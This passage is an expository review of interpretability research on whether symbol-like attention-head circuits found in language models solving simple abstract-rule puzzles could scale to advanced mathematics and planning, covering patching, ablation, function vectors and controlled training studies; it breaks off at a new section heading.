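# Do the Symbol-Like Mechanisms Found in Small Reasoning Tasks Scale to Advanced Mathematics and Strategic Planning?

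## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A model given the line "cat dog cat, red up red, sun hat" will very likely continue with "sun". The words have little to do with each other, so the model can't rely on which words tend to occur together and has to detect that the third item repeats the first. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Llama3-70B on 2,000 puzzles of this kind, built from random English tokens, and it got 95% of them right. They then traced the ability to a fairly sparse set of internal parts that do roughly what a symbolic computer program would do.

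Other language models now do research mathematics. They have found counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and the unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes both results and adds that the full details of how the models reached them are not public.

Could a model use the same mechanism to complete "sun hat" as it does to refute a conjecture or plan many moves ahead in a game? This is plausible because proofs use letters to stand for arbitrary things, and planning requires keeping track of where each piece is. But similarity between two tasks is weak evidence about what happens inside a model that does both.

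### How a transformer processes text

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing newcomers the inside of a model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

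The vector at each position is a running total. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless another layer deletes it. In large models the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, which leaves room to store a word's identity in one set of directions and its role in another.

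Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At position *i* it compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector at position *i* and at every earlier position *j*, turns the matches into weights *A*ᵢⱼ that sum to one, and collects a weighted sum of "value" vectors:

*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head fetches from is separable from what it fetches. So a head could, in principle, find a position by its role and fetch whichever word is there. A feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron, transforms each vector on its own and moves nothing between positions. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding these layers than understanding attention, so a published mechanism that consists only of heads may be incomplete.

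After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run uses only the trained weights and the text so far.

This arrangement limits how many dependent steps a model can complete in a single run, because information can pass through only as many layers as the model has. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, gets around this limit. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, each step becomes input to later runs. A mechanism that can handle two or three steps per run could then be used to solve a problem with several hundred, as long as the model writes each result down correctly. This makes success on a long problem hard to interpret, since the model may have linked the steps through the written text rather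 than within a single run.

### Variables, binding and dereferencing

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) illustrates what a symbolic program does with an instruction that multiplies the cost of an item by the number ordered. "Item cost" and "number ordered" are variables, names that can stand for any value. Binding attaches a particular value to a variable, which Marcus pictures as filling a labelled bucket. Dereferencing is the reverse step, in which the program uses a reference to a storage place to fetch whatever is in it.

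A symbolic program would solve the word puzzle by binding A to "sun" and B to "hat", inferring the rule A-B-A from the two finished examples, determining that an A comes next, and looking up the value of A to get "sun". The attention heads that Yang and colleagues identified do approximately this, in three stages.

An operation over variables works as well on new values as on familiar ones, whereas a table of past cases gives no answer for a new case. Marcus trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110. That inference is defensible, since the last digit had always been 0, but people who see the same examples answer 1111. Even infants seem to generalise this way. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then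 attended longer to new sequences that broke the pattern, such as the ABB sequence "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". Yang and colleagues later gave Llama3-70B the same two patterns.

### The dispute over symbols

The classic argument that thought needs symbols is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand one and not the other, because each entry is memorised separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers must build sentences by arranging shared parts in a structure, and that thoughts are built the same way. Symbol systems have such parts by construction, but neural networks, which the literature of the time called connectionist models,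 may or may not have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might *implement* a symbol system, as transistors implement a program, but then the explanation of thought would still rest on the symbols.

Several replies attacked the premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the complaint to symbol systems. In his argument, as retold in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine can compute over "John", "Mary" and "loves" as separate parts and still handle only one of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant that such a machine can be built,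 but creating the gap takes extra rules, so a symbol system, unlike a network, is systematic by default.

The most constructive answer came from Paul Smolensky, who worked out how vectors could hold structure at all. Suppose a network stores a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then come out identical. Smolensky's remedy was to combine each word (the filler) with a vector for its role, using an operation called the tensor product, before adding:

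cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

The product is a grid of numbers, one for each pairing of an entry in the filler with an entry in the role. In Marcus's worked example, John is (1, 1, 0) and the role of agent is (0, 1, 1), so "John as agent" is a three-by-three grid with 0 1 1 in each of the top two rows and zeros in the third. Giving John a different role changes the grid. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a simple linear procedure can recover exactly who fills which role.

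Smolensky proposed this as a design. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that ordinary networks develop something close to it without being designed to. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, they edited the internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" into the lawyer's part of the sentence, and the model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". About 90% of all the edits they tried on this model had the intended effect. McCoy and colleagues conclude that such networks are approximately symbolic, which seems right given that the success rate is high but well short of 100%.

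Goodale and Mascarenhas say the challenge is still unmet, in part because a network that merely behaves systematically doesn't explain why minds *must* be systematic. That is a fair objection to networks as a theory of human thought, but it has less force when the question is what a particular trained model does. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, come close to the opposite view, arguing that modern networks perform comparably to people on the abilities that once seemed to require symbols, and that people are less systematic than the classical picture supposes.

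The essay on mathematical intelligence takes the connectionist side further. It argues that symbols are mainly external tools, such as equations and programs, which people and models learn to use and partly internalise, while intuition and pattern recognition drive the search for a proof. If so, a symbol-like mechanism inside a model could be real and useful but still be a minor part of how the model does mathematics.

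Marcus (2003), in *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, argues that symbol manipulation is a family of separable hypotheses. One concerns representing relations between variables, and another concerns recursively structured representations, in which expressions are nested inside expressions. The "sun hat" puzzle involves only relations between variables, so it doesn't test the recursive structure that advanced mathematics relies heavily on.

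### Patching, ablation and probing

Researchers who want to know how a model produces an answer look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out a particular computation. They mostly use three methods.

In activation patching, researchers copy a model's internal activity from its run on one input into its run on another and check how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after a researcher copies in one internal state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying activity from a working run into a broken one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying it the other way shows what is necessary to maintain it. If an answer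 needs both component A and component B, corrupting A in the working run is enough to lose the answer, but restoring A alone in a run where both are broken doesn't recover it.

Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see whether the model needs it. In an example that Heimersheim and Nanda use, John and Mary visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. If disabling a head that supplies "Mary" stops the model from predicting "Mary", the model needed that head. But some models have backup heads, which are normally idle in the task and take over when the main one fails, so ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

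A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's internal activity. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a probe that predicts which variable a reference in computer code points to, using the vector at that reference. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is separate from the model and can pick up on information that every later layer ignores. Lincroft and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that observe, which show what a model represents, from methods that intervene, which show what it uses.

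Patching also has a limit that matters for the question of scale. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result traces only the difference between the prompts in the experiment and doesn't show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt. A perfect account of how a model finishes "sun hat" therefore doesn't, by itself, explain what the same model does with an integral.

### Three claims that "it scales" can mean

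In this report, a symbol-like mechanism is a part of a network that processes an item according to its role in a pattern, largely regardless of which item it is. Saying that such a mechanism "scales" to mathematics or planning could mean any of three things.

The reuse claim is that the components found in the small task also contribute causally to performance on the harder one. Switching off the "sun hat" heads would support this claim if it hurt a model's algebra or planning much more than switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers. Because the claim is about particular components, a model that solved the harder task with a similar procedure in different heads would count against it.

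The depth claim is that the mechanism can be applied many times in a row without breaking down. It might not hold, because the symbols are approximate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only about 37% of the time. Researchers can test the claim by increasing the composition depth, which is the number of dependent steps in a problem, while keeping everything else about the problem the same, and checking whether the mechanism still works at each step.

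The sufficiency claim is the most ambitious, since it says the mechanism accounts for most of a model's success in the harder domain. A direct test would replace all activity outside the mechanism with activity from unrelated problems and measure how much of the success remains. The reuse claim can hold even if the sufficiency claim fails, because attention heads that track what *x* stands for might be necessary for a proof but contribute nothing to choosing which lemma to try.

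All of these differ from the familiar finding that performance rises with model size. A larger model may have learned more theorems or write better intermediate steps, and either would raise its scores whether or not it used a symbol-like mechanism. Even a perfect score can leave the mechanism undetermined. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on ABA and ABB puzzles, varying how much a token's identity revealed about its role. All the models scored near the maximum on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on. Yet when Li and Webb swapped the internal code for "A" with the code for "B", the answer flipped as predicted 98% of the time in models trained on tokens that revealed nothing about their role, and almost never in models trained on tokens that revealed it completely.

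## Circuit studies of abstract rule learning in language models

Yang and colleagues first described the three stages in February 2025, after examining the internals of one model, Llama3-70B. That July, they published an expanded version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that covers 13 models and two more kinds of puzzle.

A typical prompt in their experiments has three lines:

```
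iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first two lines are finished examples, or "shots", of the ABA rule, so this is a two-shot prompt. The model has to supply the token after the last caret, which is "ks" here and would be "ixe" if the examples followed ABB. The tokens are random, and none appears in more than one line. Llama3-70B scored 95% in this setting.

### Three kinds of attention head

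Yang and colleagues based their hypothesis on the abstractor, a modified transformer designed so that attention would pass on only the relations between tokens. Its queries and keys compare tokens as usual, but its values come from a separate list of learned labels that carries no information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues suspected that ordinary transformers had learned to do much the same thing in three stages.

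Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third token of each finished example. At the second "iac", the query represents the token "iac" and matches the key of the first "iac". The value that the head retrieves should encode only the match's position, the first slot of the line, and not the token itself. The head adds this value to the residual stream, where it acts as the label A. In an ABB example, the match would be in the second slot and the label would be B.

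Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the final caret, where the model must answer. They collect the labels from the ends of the finished examples and predict that another A comes next. They are named after induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by how they continue repeated text. If X was followed by Y earlier in the prompt and X has just appeared again, an induction head attends to Y and makes the model more likely to produce it. This works on arbitrary tokens, but it can't solve the puzzle above because neither "ks" nor "ixe" appeared earlier.

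Symbolic induction heads are almost unrelated to ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues gave every head in the model a score for each type, using a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens to measure ordinary induction. The correlation between the two scores was 0.13 in the first version of the paper and 0.11 in the final version.

In the late layers, retrieval heads turn the predicted label back into a token, which is the dereferencing step of a symbolic program. The query carries the label A and matches the key at the position labelled A in the unfinished line, where the value carries the literal token "ks".

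Retrieval only works if the model has already bound A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a marker to the vector at the position of "ks", as earlier work on how models bind entities to their attributes suggests. They didn't test this assumption directly.

### Patching one puzzle, token by token

The main test uses pairs of prompts in which the same tokens play different roles. Here is the example that Yang and colleagues work through, without the carets:

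| Run | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Prompt 1, with abstraction heads patched from prompt 2 | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ixe |

In both prompts, "iac" is the third token of the first example, but it repeats the line's first token in prompt 1, making it an A, and the second token in prompt 2, making it a B. The same is true of "ptest" in the second example. The correct answer to both prompts is "ks".

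Suppose a researcher records an abstraction head's output at the final "iac" and the final "ptest" of prompt 2, then inserts it at the same two places while the model processes prompt 1. If the head represents the token's identity, this should change nothing, because both prompts have the same tokens at those places. If it represents the token's role, the model should now treat the two examples in prompt 1 as ending in B. The induction heads should then predict B, and the retrieval heads should retrieve "ixe", the second token of prompt 1's unfinished line. Neither prompt leads to "ixe" on its own, so the patch can't work by copying over a finished answer.

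Yang and colleagues looked for symbolic induction heads using the same pair of prompts, but patched at the final caret. They looked for retrieval heads by keeping the ABA rule in both prompts and reversing only the unfinished line, so prompt 2 ended in "ixe ks" and its answer was "ixe". The predicted role is then A in both prompts and only the literal token differs, so patching should have an effect at the retrieval heads but not at the other two kinds.

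They measured the effect with a causal mediation score. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts these scores to probabilities. For the example in the table, the mediation score is

*s* = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks", with the patch) − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks", without it)

A positive value means the patch moved the model towards the answer the hypothesis predicts. Zero means the patch had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the model away from that answer.

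Patching a head can produce a positive score without changing the model's answer. Suppose "ks" starts with a lead of 6 and patching one head cuts the lead to 5. The score is 1, and the odds of "ixe" against "ks" rise by a factor of about 2.7, but the model still answers "ks". With two examples in the prompt, the highest scores for single heads in the 70B model were around 0.5 for abstraction heads and around 1 for the other two kinds. So each head supplies only part of the signal that controls the answer.

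Few of the model's 5,120 heads had significant scores, and those that did fell mostly in the predicted order of early, middle and late layers. The first version based this analysis on only 20 prompts. The final version used 200 for each kind of head, with a significance threshold strict enough that the chance of even one head passing it by luck was below 5%. The small sample is therefore no longer much of a concern for this analysis.

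### Attention, similarity and ablation

The attention patterns matched the account. In averages over 1,378 correctly answered prompts per rule, abstraction heads at the third token of an example attended to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads at the final caret attended to the last tokens of the finished examples, and retrieval heads there attended to the correct answer in the unfinished line.

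To find out what the queries, keys and values encode, Yang and colleagues built four prompts from each of 40 token sets, so that a given token had role A in some prompts and role B in others. Vectors that encode roles should be similar when their roles match, and those that encode tokens should be similar when their tokens match. The table gives the correlation between the measured similarities and each ideal pattern.

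| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | token 0.41, role 0.30 | token 0.22, role 0.62 | token 0.17, role 0.67 |
| Symbolic induction | slot in the line 0.63, preceding role 0.33 | slot in the line 0.73, preceding role 0.29 | token 0.19, role 0.69 |
| Retrieval | token 0.06, role 0.57 | token 0.23, role 0.50 | token 0.55, role 0.07 |

Retrieval heads fit the hypothesis well, since their queries mostly carry roles and their values mostly carry tokens. Abstraction heads fit less well, because their keys resembled the role pattern more than the token-identity pattern the hypothesis predicts. Yang and colleagues describe these keys as a mixture of the two.

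ABA and ABB puzzles can't show whether the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads track the preceding role or the slot in the line. A separate experiment used four-token rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to distinguish the two, and the results clearly favored the slot. These heads seem to line up the examples and look up which role filled the same slot before. This works well for a prompt laid out in rows of equal length, but the steps of a proof don't line up like this, so a model would need some other way of finding the relevant earlier step.

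The outputs of abstraction heads correlated 0.56 with the role pattern but also 0.24 with the token pattern, so the "variables" retain some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to decode the role from prompts with one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with completely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6% for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. The role is therefore available in a form that doesn't depend on the token, though a probe can't show that later layers use only that form.

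The model may be more accurate when it represents the roles more clearly. In symbolic induction heads, the correlation with the role pattern was 0.63 when the model answered correctly and 0.49 when it didn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that imprecise variables might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same.

Finally, they switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the highest mediation scores. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. The analysis used only 40 prompts, up from 20 in the first version, but the difference between the conditions was very large.

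The ablations show that the model needs these heads for the puzzle. But Yang and colleagues measured only performance on the puzzle, so the ablations don't test the reuse claim. They also don't rule out that the model needs these heads for everything it does, which would make them important but not specifically symbolic.

### Which models have the circuit, and when it starts to work

The 13 models in the final version come from four families: GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. With ten examples in the prompt, all nine models outside the GPT-2 family were nearly perfect on the puzzles and had significant heads of all three kinds in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, but very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

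Yang and colleagues infer that the mechanism may emerge only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Gemma-2 model, which has the full circuit, has 2 billion parameters, only slightly more than the 1.5 billion of the largest GPT-2 model. Even the small models that Li and Webb trained could develop such mechanisms.

A model can also have the circuit and still fail. Wessel (2026) found this in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* by varying the number of examples given to three small models. Gemma 2-2B solved only 17% of ABA puzzles after one example, but 93% after four and 99% after ten. Wessel found that mostly the same heads were involved throughout and that their effects grew with more examples. For instance, the mediation score of the leading symbolic induction head on ABB puzzles rose from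 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten.

Wessel computed the one-example scores only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit might have been absent from the many failures. Wessel's patching experiments address this objection. Copying the activity of all three kinds of head from a ten-example run into a one-example run raised accuracy on ABA puzzles from 17% to 88%, so the rest of the model could use the signal when it was strong enough.

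Wessel then removed the examples. A prompt with only two tokens and their carets doesn't indicate the rule, and Gemma 2-2B continued it in line with ABA only 1% of the time. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of the model's 208 heads, from a ten-example ABA run raised this to 56%. Patching from an ABB run instead raised the rate at which the model chose the second token from 8% to 73%. Patching the same number of heads from outside the circuit had almost no effect.

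The 56% probably overstates how much of this is rule-following. The ten-example prompt ended in the same two tokens as the empty one, so the output of its retrieval heads already contained the answer, and patching those heads alone raised accuracy to 18%. A cleaner test patches only the symbolic induction heads, using a run with entirely different tokens so the patch can't contain the answer. This raised accuracy from 1% to 23%, a much smaller effect, but one that can only come from information about the rule.

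How well the signal carries over to new tokens varies between models. In Llama 3.1-8B, patches to the symbolic induction heads worked about as well when taken from runs with different tokens (39%) as from runs with the same tokens (36%). In Qwen 3-4B, using different tokens cut the effect on ABB puzzles roughly in half, to 27%, and neither kind of patch had much effect on ABA puzzles. So the variables are more abstract in some models than in others, even though all three models have the same three stages.

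A low score after one or two examples is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the mechanism, because the prompt may not have activated it strongly enough.

### Symbolic induction heads and function vectors

Wessel's results connect the circuit to an earlier finding. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model given a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, forms a compact internal summary of that task, called a function vector.

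To extract a function vector, the researchers recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. On these prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The heads that did most to restore the correct answer carried the task, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs. In GPT-J, they used just ten heads.

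Adding this vector to the residual stream makes a model perform the task with no examples. Across six tasks, including translation into French and naming capital cities, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 (70B).

Yang and colleagues found that heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads also tended to produce function vectors. The correlation was 0.82 in the first version of their study and 0.86 in the final one. They conclude that these are essentially the same heads, and that a function vector can serve a symbolic computation where relevant.

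Wessel tested this causally by building a function vector for each rule from ten-example runs of Gemma 2-2B and adding it to prompts with no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. The vector is an average over many prompts with different tokens, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. Switching off the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13%, because the vector supplied the rule but the model could no longer retrieve the token. Switching off the symbolic induction heads instead left accuracy at 65% on ABA and did not reduce it on ABB. The injected vector can therefore largely replace the second stage of the circuit, but not the third.

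Wessel obtained these figures by multiplying the vector by 25 before adding it. At its natural strength, the vector raised accuracy to only 2%. The experiment shows what the retrieval stage can do with a strong signal, which may be quite different from the signal it normally receives.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with ordinary induction heads by ablation and concluded that the function-vector heads drive learning from examples in a prompt. If symbolic induction heads are the same heads, they contribute to far more than ABA puzzles. But function-vector heads also support tasks such as naming a country's capital, which requires a stored fact and no variables. Finding these heads active during a mathematics problem would therefore not be enough to show that the model was manipulating symbols.

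Function vectors are also less abstract than they first seemed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations between words, such as antonym and past tense, from prompts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

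In one example, Llama-3.1-70B tends to translate "salty" into French. Adding the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with a bracket.

Opiełka and colleagues found attention heads that represent a relation in much the same way whatever the prompt's format. They call the summed output of these heads a concept vector, and the one for antonyms raised "sweet" by 35 points even when it came from multiple-choice prompts. But in Llama-3.1-70B, the 20 heads that encoded relations most consistently included none of the 20 with the largest causal effect on answers. Concept vectors also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

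This finding is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who changed the tokens and kept the layout fixed, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout and didn't test ABA puzzles. But it narrows what "abstract" means here, because a role signal can be independent of the token and still depend on the format of the prompt. This matters for mathematics, which presents the same structure in equations, prose and code. However, when Opiełka and colleagues patched activity from one format into another, they found the same causal heads as before, so a model may well reuse its heads across formats even though the signals they carry differ.

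### Letter strings and word analogies

Yang and colleagues also tested two harder tasks, again with two finished examples per prompt. In letter-string analogies, the model sees one string change and has to make the same change to another, such as [w x y]. In one version the last letter moves forward in the alphabet, as in [i j k] → [i j l]. In the other the first letter moves back, as in [j k l] → [i k l]. Llama-3.1-70B got all three letters right in 99.2% of forward problems and 82.0% of backward ones.

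The word analogies used synonyms or antonyms. After "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave", the model has to complete "lazy" with a synonym such as "idle". After "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", it has to complete "energetic" with an antonym, again "idle". The model scored 77.0% on synonyms and 88.4% on antonyms, but it only had to rate the right word above one particular wrong word, so guessing would give 50%.

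Unlike ABA puzzles, the letter strings require a step beyond retrieval, because the changed letter isn't in the part of the prompt the model retrieves from. The model can retrieve the "y" of [w x y], but it still has to turn it into "z". Yang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers had most of their causal effect after the retrieval heads had appeared, which suggests that the model first retrieves the letter and then changes it. If so, the lookup circuit can feed its result into another computation, which any use of variables in mathematics would need.

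The same three-stage arrangement appeared in both new tasks, but the evidence that the same heads were involved is weaker. The table shows how strongly the heads' mediation scores correlated between tasks.

| Kind of head | ABA/ABB and letter strings | ABA/ABB and word analogies | Letter strings and word analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
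| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The circuits for the random-token puzzles and the letter strings overlap moderately in the second and third stages and little in the first. Wessel found a similar pattern in Gemma 2-2B, where the same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head led in both tasks, but the abstraction heads differed. Plausibly, each task needs its own way of recognising a relation, while the later stages are partly shared.

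The word analogy results fit the reuse claim poorly. Abstraction and retrieval heads had almost nothing in common with those in the other tasks. Even within the task, symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. A general-purpose operation over variables would not divide by relation like this. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a shared strategy with some specialisation by task and relation. This supports a recurring procedure, a weaker finding than reuse of the same components.

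All these tasks are also shallow. The model infers one relation from examples in a fixed layout and applies it to one new case. It never has to use the result of one rule as the input to another, or decide which of many known rules to try. Wessel describes the ABA task as essentially a three-column table with a copy operation. Even the hardest letter-string problem composes only about two steps, if fetching a letter and changing it count separately.

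The closest result to composition in this line of work comes from Todd and colleagues, who combined function vectors arithmetically. Some of the resulting vectors made the model perform a task that combined the original tasks, though only to some extent. The researchers did the combining themselves, whereas a model that chains rules on its own has to produce each intermediate result in a form that its next step can use.

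## Controlled training experiments: when symbol-like mechanisms appear

Yang and colleagues found their three-stage circuit in models that had already been trained on huge amounts of text, so their results can't explain why the circuit is there. One way to find out is to train small networks from scratch and vary the training data, as Li and Webb did with a shortened version of the ABA puzzle.

The standard network used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, and was trained only on puzzles. Each prompt had five tokens: a finished example and the first two tokens of another. The network had to predict the sixth.

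The trained networks reproduced only the abstraction stage of the larger models' circuit. Three heads in an early layer labelled the example's last token as an A or a B, regardless of which token it was. But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the network kept the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated whichever one the rule required into the part that determines the output. The results below therefore concern what makes a network represent roles, and provide little evidence about how large models come to apply them.

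### The flip rate

Take the prompt "red up red sun hat", which a trained network completes with "sun". Li and Webb wanted to change the role of the second "red" from A to B without changing the word. They averaged the network's internal activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call these averages *e*_A and *e*_B. Because the tokens match, the difference between the averages should reflect only the role. While the network processes the prompt, they then edit its activity *z* at the second "red", in every layer at once:

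*z* → *z* − *e*_A + *e*_B

Whatever is specific to the word "red" stays in *z*. If the network relies on a role code shared by all tokens, it should now treat the example as ABB and answer "hat". The flip rate is the fraction of test prompts on which the network gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

A high flip rate is strong evidence of a role code, because merely confusing the network wouldn't reliably produce "hat". A low rate is harder to interpret, since the network might represent roles in some form that a single pair of averages doesn't capture.

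### Four kinds of data diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways, and each time the more diverse data produced the higher flip rate. They measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

| What they varied | Flip rate with less diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
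| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

The networks trained on very few prompts couldn't solve new puzzles, so it is no surprise that they lacked the mechanism. The comparison between two rules and ten is confounded by pattern length, because the two rules were ABA and ABB while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBA. The longer patterns may have contributed to the difference.

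The last row, which Li and Webb call role-token bias, is the most revealing. At 100% bias, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. Suppose "red" and "sun" are always A, and "up" and "hat" are always B. The network then doesn't need to compare tokens, because "red" in third place is enough to identify the rule as ABA. The biased networks mentioned earlier could therefore score near the maximum on ordinary new prompts with a flip rate close to zero.

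Li and Webb then reversed the roles, as in "up red up hat sun", where the answer is "hat". With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained at 100% bias failed this test, but those trained without bias did well.

Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test at every level of bias. A plausible reason is that learning a role for each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them, so the networks don't learn the shortcut even when it would work perfectly. In the bias experiments, Li and Webb measured flip rates on the reversed prompts, so the near-zero flip rate and the wrong answers aren't independent signs that the mechanism was missing.

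There is some theory behind the effect of diversity. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tasks in which a network learns a numerical label for each pattern and then has to label the same patterns filled with symbols it never saw in training. For an idealised transformer, they proved that the error is at most

*C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ)

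with probability at least 1 − δ − *e*^(−*cn*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *C* and *c* are constants. The diversity ρ is high when no symbol is especially likely to fill a slot. More examples shrink only the first term, so the guarantee becomes tight only if diversity grows as well. The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer learns, which is a long way from a real language model, but it points in the same direction as the experiments.

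### Networks without attention

Attention looks well suited to this sort of task because it compares tokens directly. Li and Webb removed several of its features one at a time, such as the separate queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. They then trained a network without attention, a stack of feed-forward layers that receives all the tokens at once. It reached 100% in all five runs, but took roughly 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. How such a network implements the mechanism is unknown.

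This probably doesn't contradict another theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, that plain feed-forward networks trained by standard methods can't generalise to unseen symbols, however much data they get. Li and Webb's test prompts appear to be new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. A symbol that never occurred in training is harder, because the network has had no chance to learn how to process it.

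Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, more directly dispute how widely the theorem applies. They report that a plain feed-forward network solved a task that the argument implies is impossible. They also found that as the training data became more diverse, networks with and without attention both stopped relying on memorised cases and started to use the examples in the prompt.

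Attention may still matter for long inputs. In one of Tong and Pehlevan's tasks, the network had to infer a linear relation from examples in the prompt. Plain feed-forward networks failed completely once there were more than 26 examples, while transformers continued to do well. A proof can easily contain more than 26 statements, so simple networks' success on five-token puzzles doesn't show that they could track the variables in a proof.

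### Binding entities to attributes

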